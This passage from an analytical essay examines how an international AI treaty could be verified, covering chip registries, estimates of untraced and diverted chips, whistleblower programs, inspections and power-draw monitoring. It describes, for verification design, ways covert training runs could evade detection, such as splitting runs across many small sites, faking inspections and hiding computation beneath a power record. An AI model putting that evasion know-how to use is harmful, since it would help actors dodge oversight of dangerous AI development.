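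Their other argument is that a registry can begin at the factory because the supply chain is concentrated. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A registry follows each chip separately, so spreading the chips over more sites doesn't make it less accurate. If it covered every new chip, the verifier would only have to search for hidden sites that use chips sold before the agreement began.

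Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. They expect that a verifier could trace most of these too, leaving around a million untraced. A million chips as fast as an H100 could carry out more than 30 runs the size of the worked example at the same time.

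Chips could also go missing while governments negotiate. A reader's comment on *Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate for a Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before an agreement. The effort could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000, and the worked example needs 29,000. The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

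Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting secret state programs, because even a classified project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible if the chips come from a few foreign factories, but less reassuring if the state makes its own chips and controls the sales records.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Mueller, whom it presents as the strongest sceptic. Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and considers it unrealistic, at best, to control all of that. This objection would be decisive if ordinary computers could train leading models. But as long as such training depends on specialised chips from a few factories, running a registry is a much smaller task than controlling all computing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis,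 so it remains unclear whether a registry would also have to include them.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

People who work on a training run can reveal it whatever its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices in or near the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper lists satellite images separately, as a less robust supplement. Whistleblowing and checks on who has held each chip still work for small groups of chips, which satellite images would miss.

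The formula for sites also applies to people. If 1,000 people know about a run and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 63%. But people share circumstances, just as sites share designs, and in a country that punishes informants severely, all 1,000 may stay silent. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of programs that rely on informants unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. However, governments could start these programs now, without new technology.

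Dividing a training run among many sites increases the number of people who visit them, but many of these people would know very little about the run. An electrician who connects a container of servers has little reason to suspect that it is part of a prohibited training run. If a treaty required owners to register such equipment, the electrician could at least check whether the site was registered.

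Rules can force a run to involve more sites and people. MIRI's revised draft treaty limits the memory of unregistered groups of chips as well as their speed. MIRI estimates that adding the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret divided run and require five times as many sites. In the earlier example with p = 1%, using 500 sites instead of 100 would raise the chance of finding at least one within a month from 63% to 99%. The gain would be smaller if the sites also became harder to find.

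A tip is of little use unless someone can follow it up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials or accredited auditors visit data centers, sometimes unannounced, and compare the chips' serial numbers with export records. It also warns that inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the indictment illustrates how someone could fake an inspection.

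*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists international search warrants and inspections among the ways to uncover covert projects, but these face a political obstacle as well. Since 1997 the chemical weapons treaty has let one country demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another country, but no country has ever requested one. If governments are reluctant to demand inspections even on strong suspicion, it would be hard for them to do so for a list of buildings that are mostly cold stores.

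### What power and heat data can still add

Power readings make it harder to fake an inspection. A hall that supposedly contains 10,000 working H100s should draw roughly 10 MW or more. If the meter shows 2 MW, most of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else, regardless of the labels. Cold cooling units would suggest the same thing to an observer outside the building. Satellite images can also reveal construction that an owner has not declared. Scher and colleagues value these images because they allow continuous checks without an intrusive visit.

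Power readings are much worse at showing how much undeclared work the chips at a known site have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out. Using measurements from A100 chips, they found a limit of 116% of the machine's declared capacity and showed that an operator could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to about 6% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions. A meter is therefore most useful to inspectors who already have access to the site.

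Power and heat data are most helpful for finding unknown sites once another source has narrowed the search. Suppose a supplier reports that someone is running undeclared AI servers in a town that has 200 customers with steady loads. The test from the base-rate example would produce about ten false alarms there instead of 5,000, and inspectors could visit every flagged site in a day. Surrey's police similarly took tips about cannabis farms first and then checked the electricity records.

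A registry can also narrow the search by setting an upper limit on how much there could be to find. If 50,000 H100s are missing, they can draw at most about 70 MW with cooling and fill about 170 sites like those in the worked example. The verifier has an upper limit on the base rate instead of a guess, and can estimate how many inspections will find nothing.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies have less reason and less ability to hide them, but that chip tracking matters more between rival states. The two methods also reinforce each other. If monitors can reliably detect large sites, a developer who wants to avoid notice has to use small ones, which need more chips for the same run. By the rough estimate earlier, a chip registry would have to lose track of nearly four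 times as many chips for a run across 1,000 sites as for a run at a single site.
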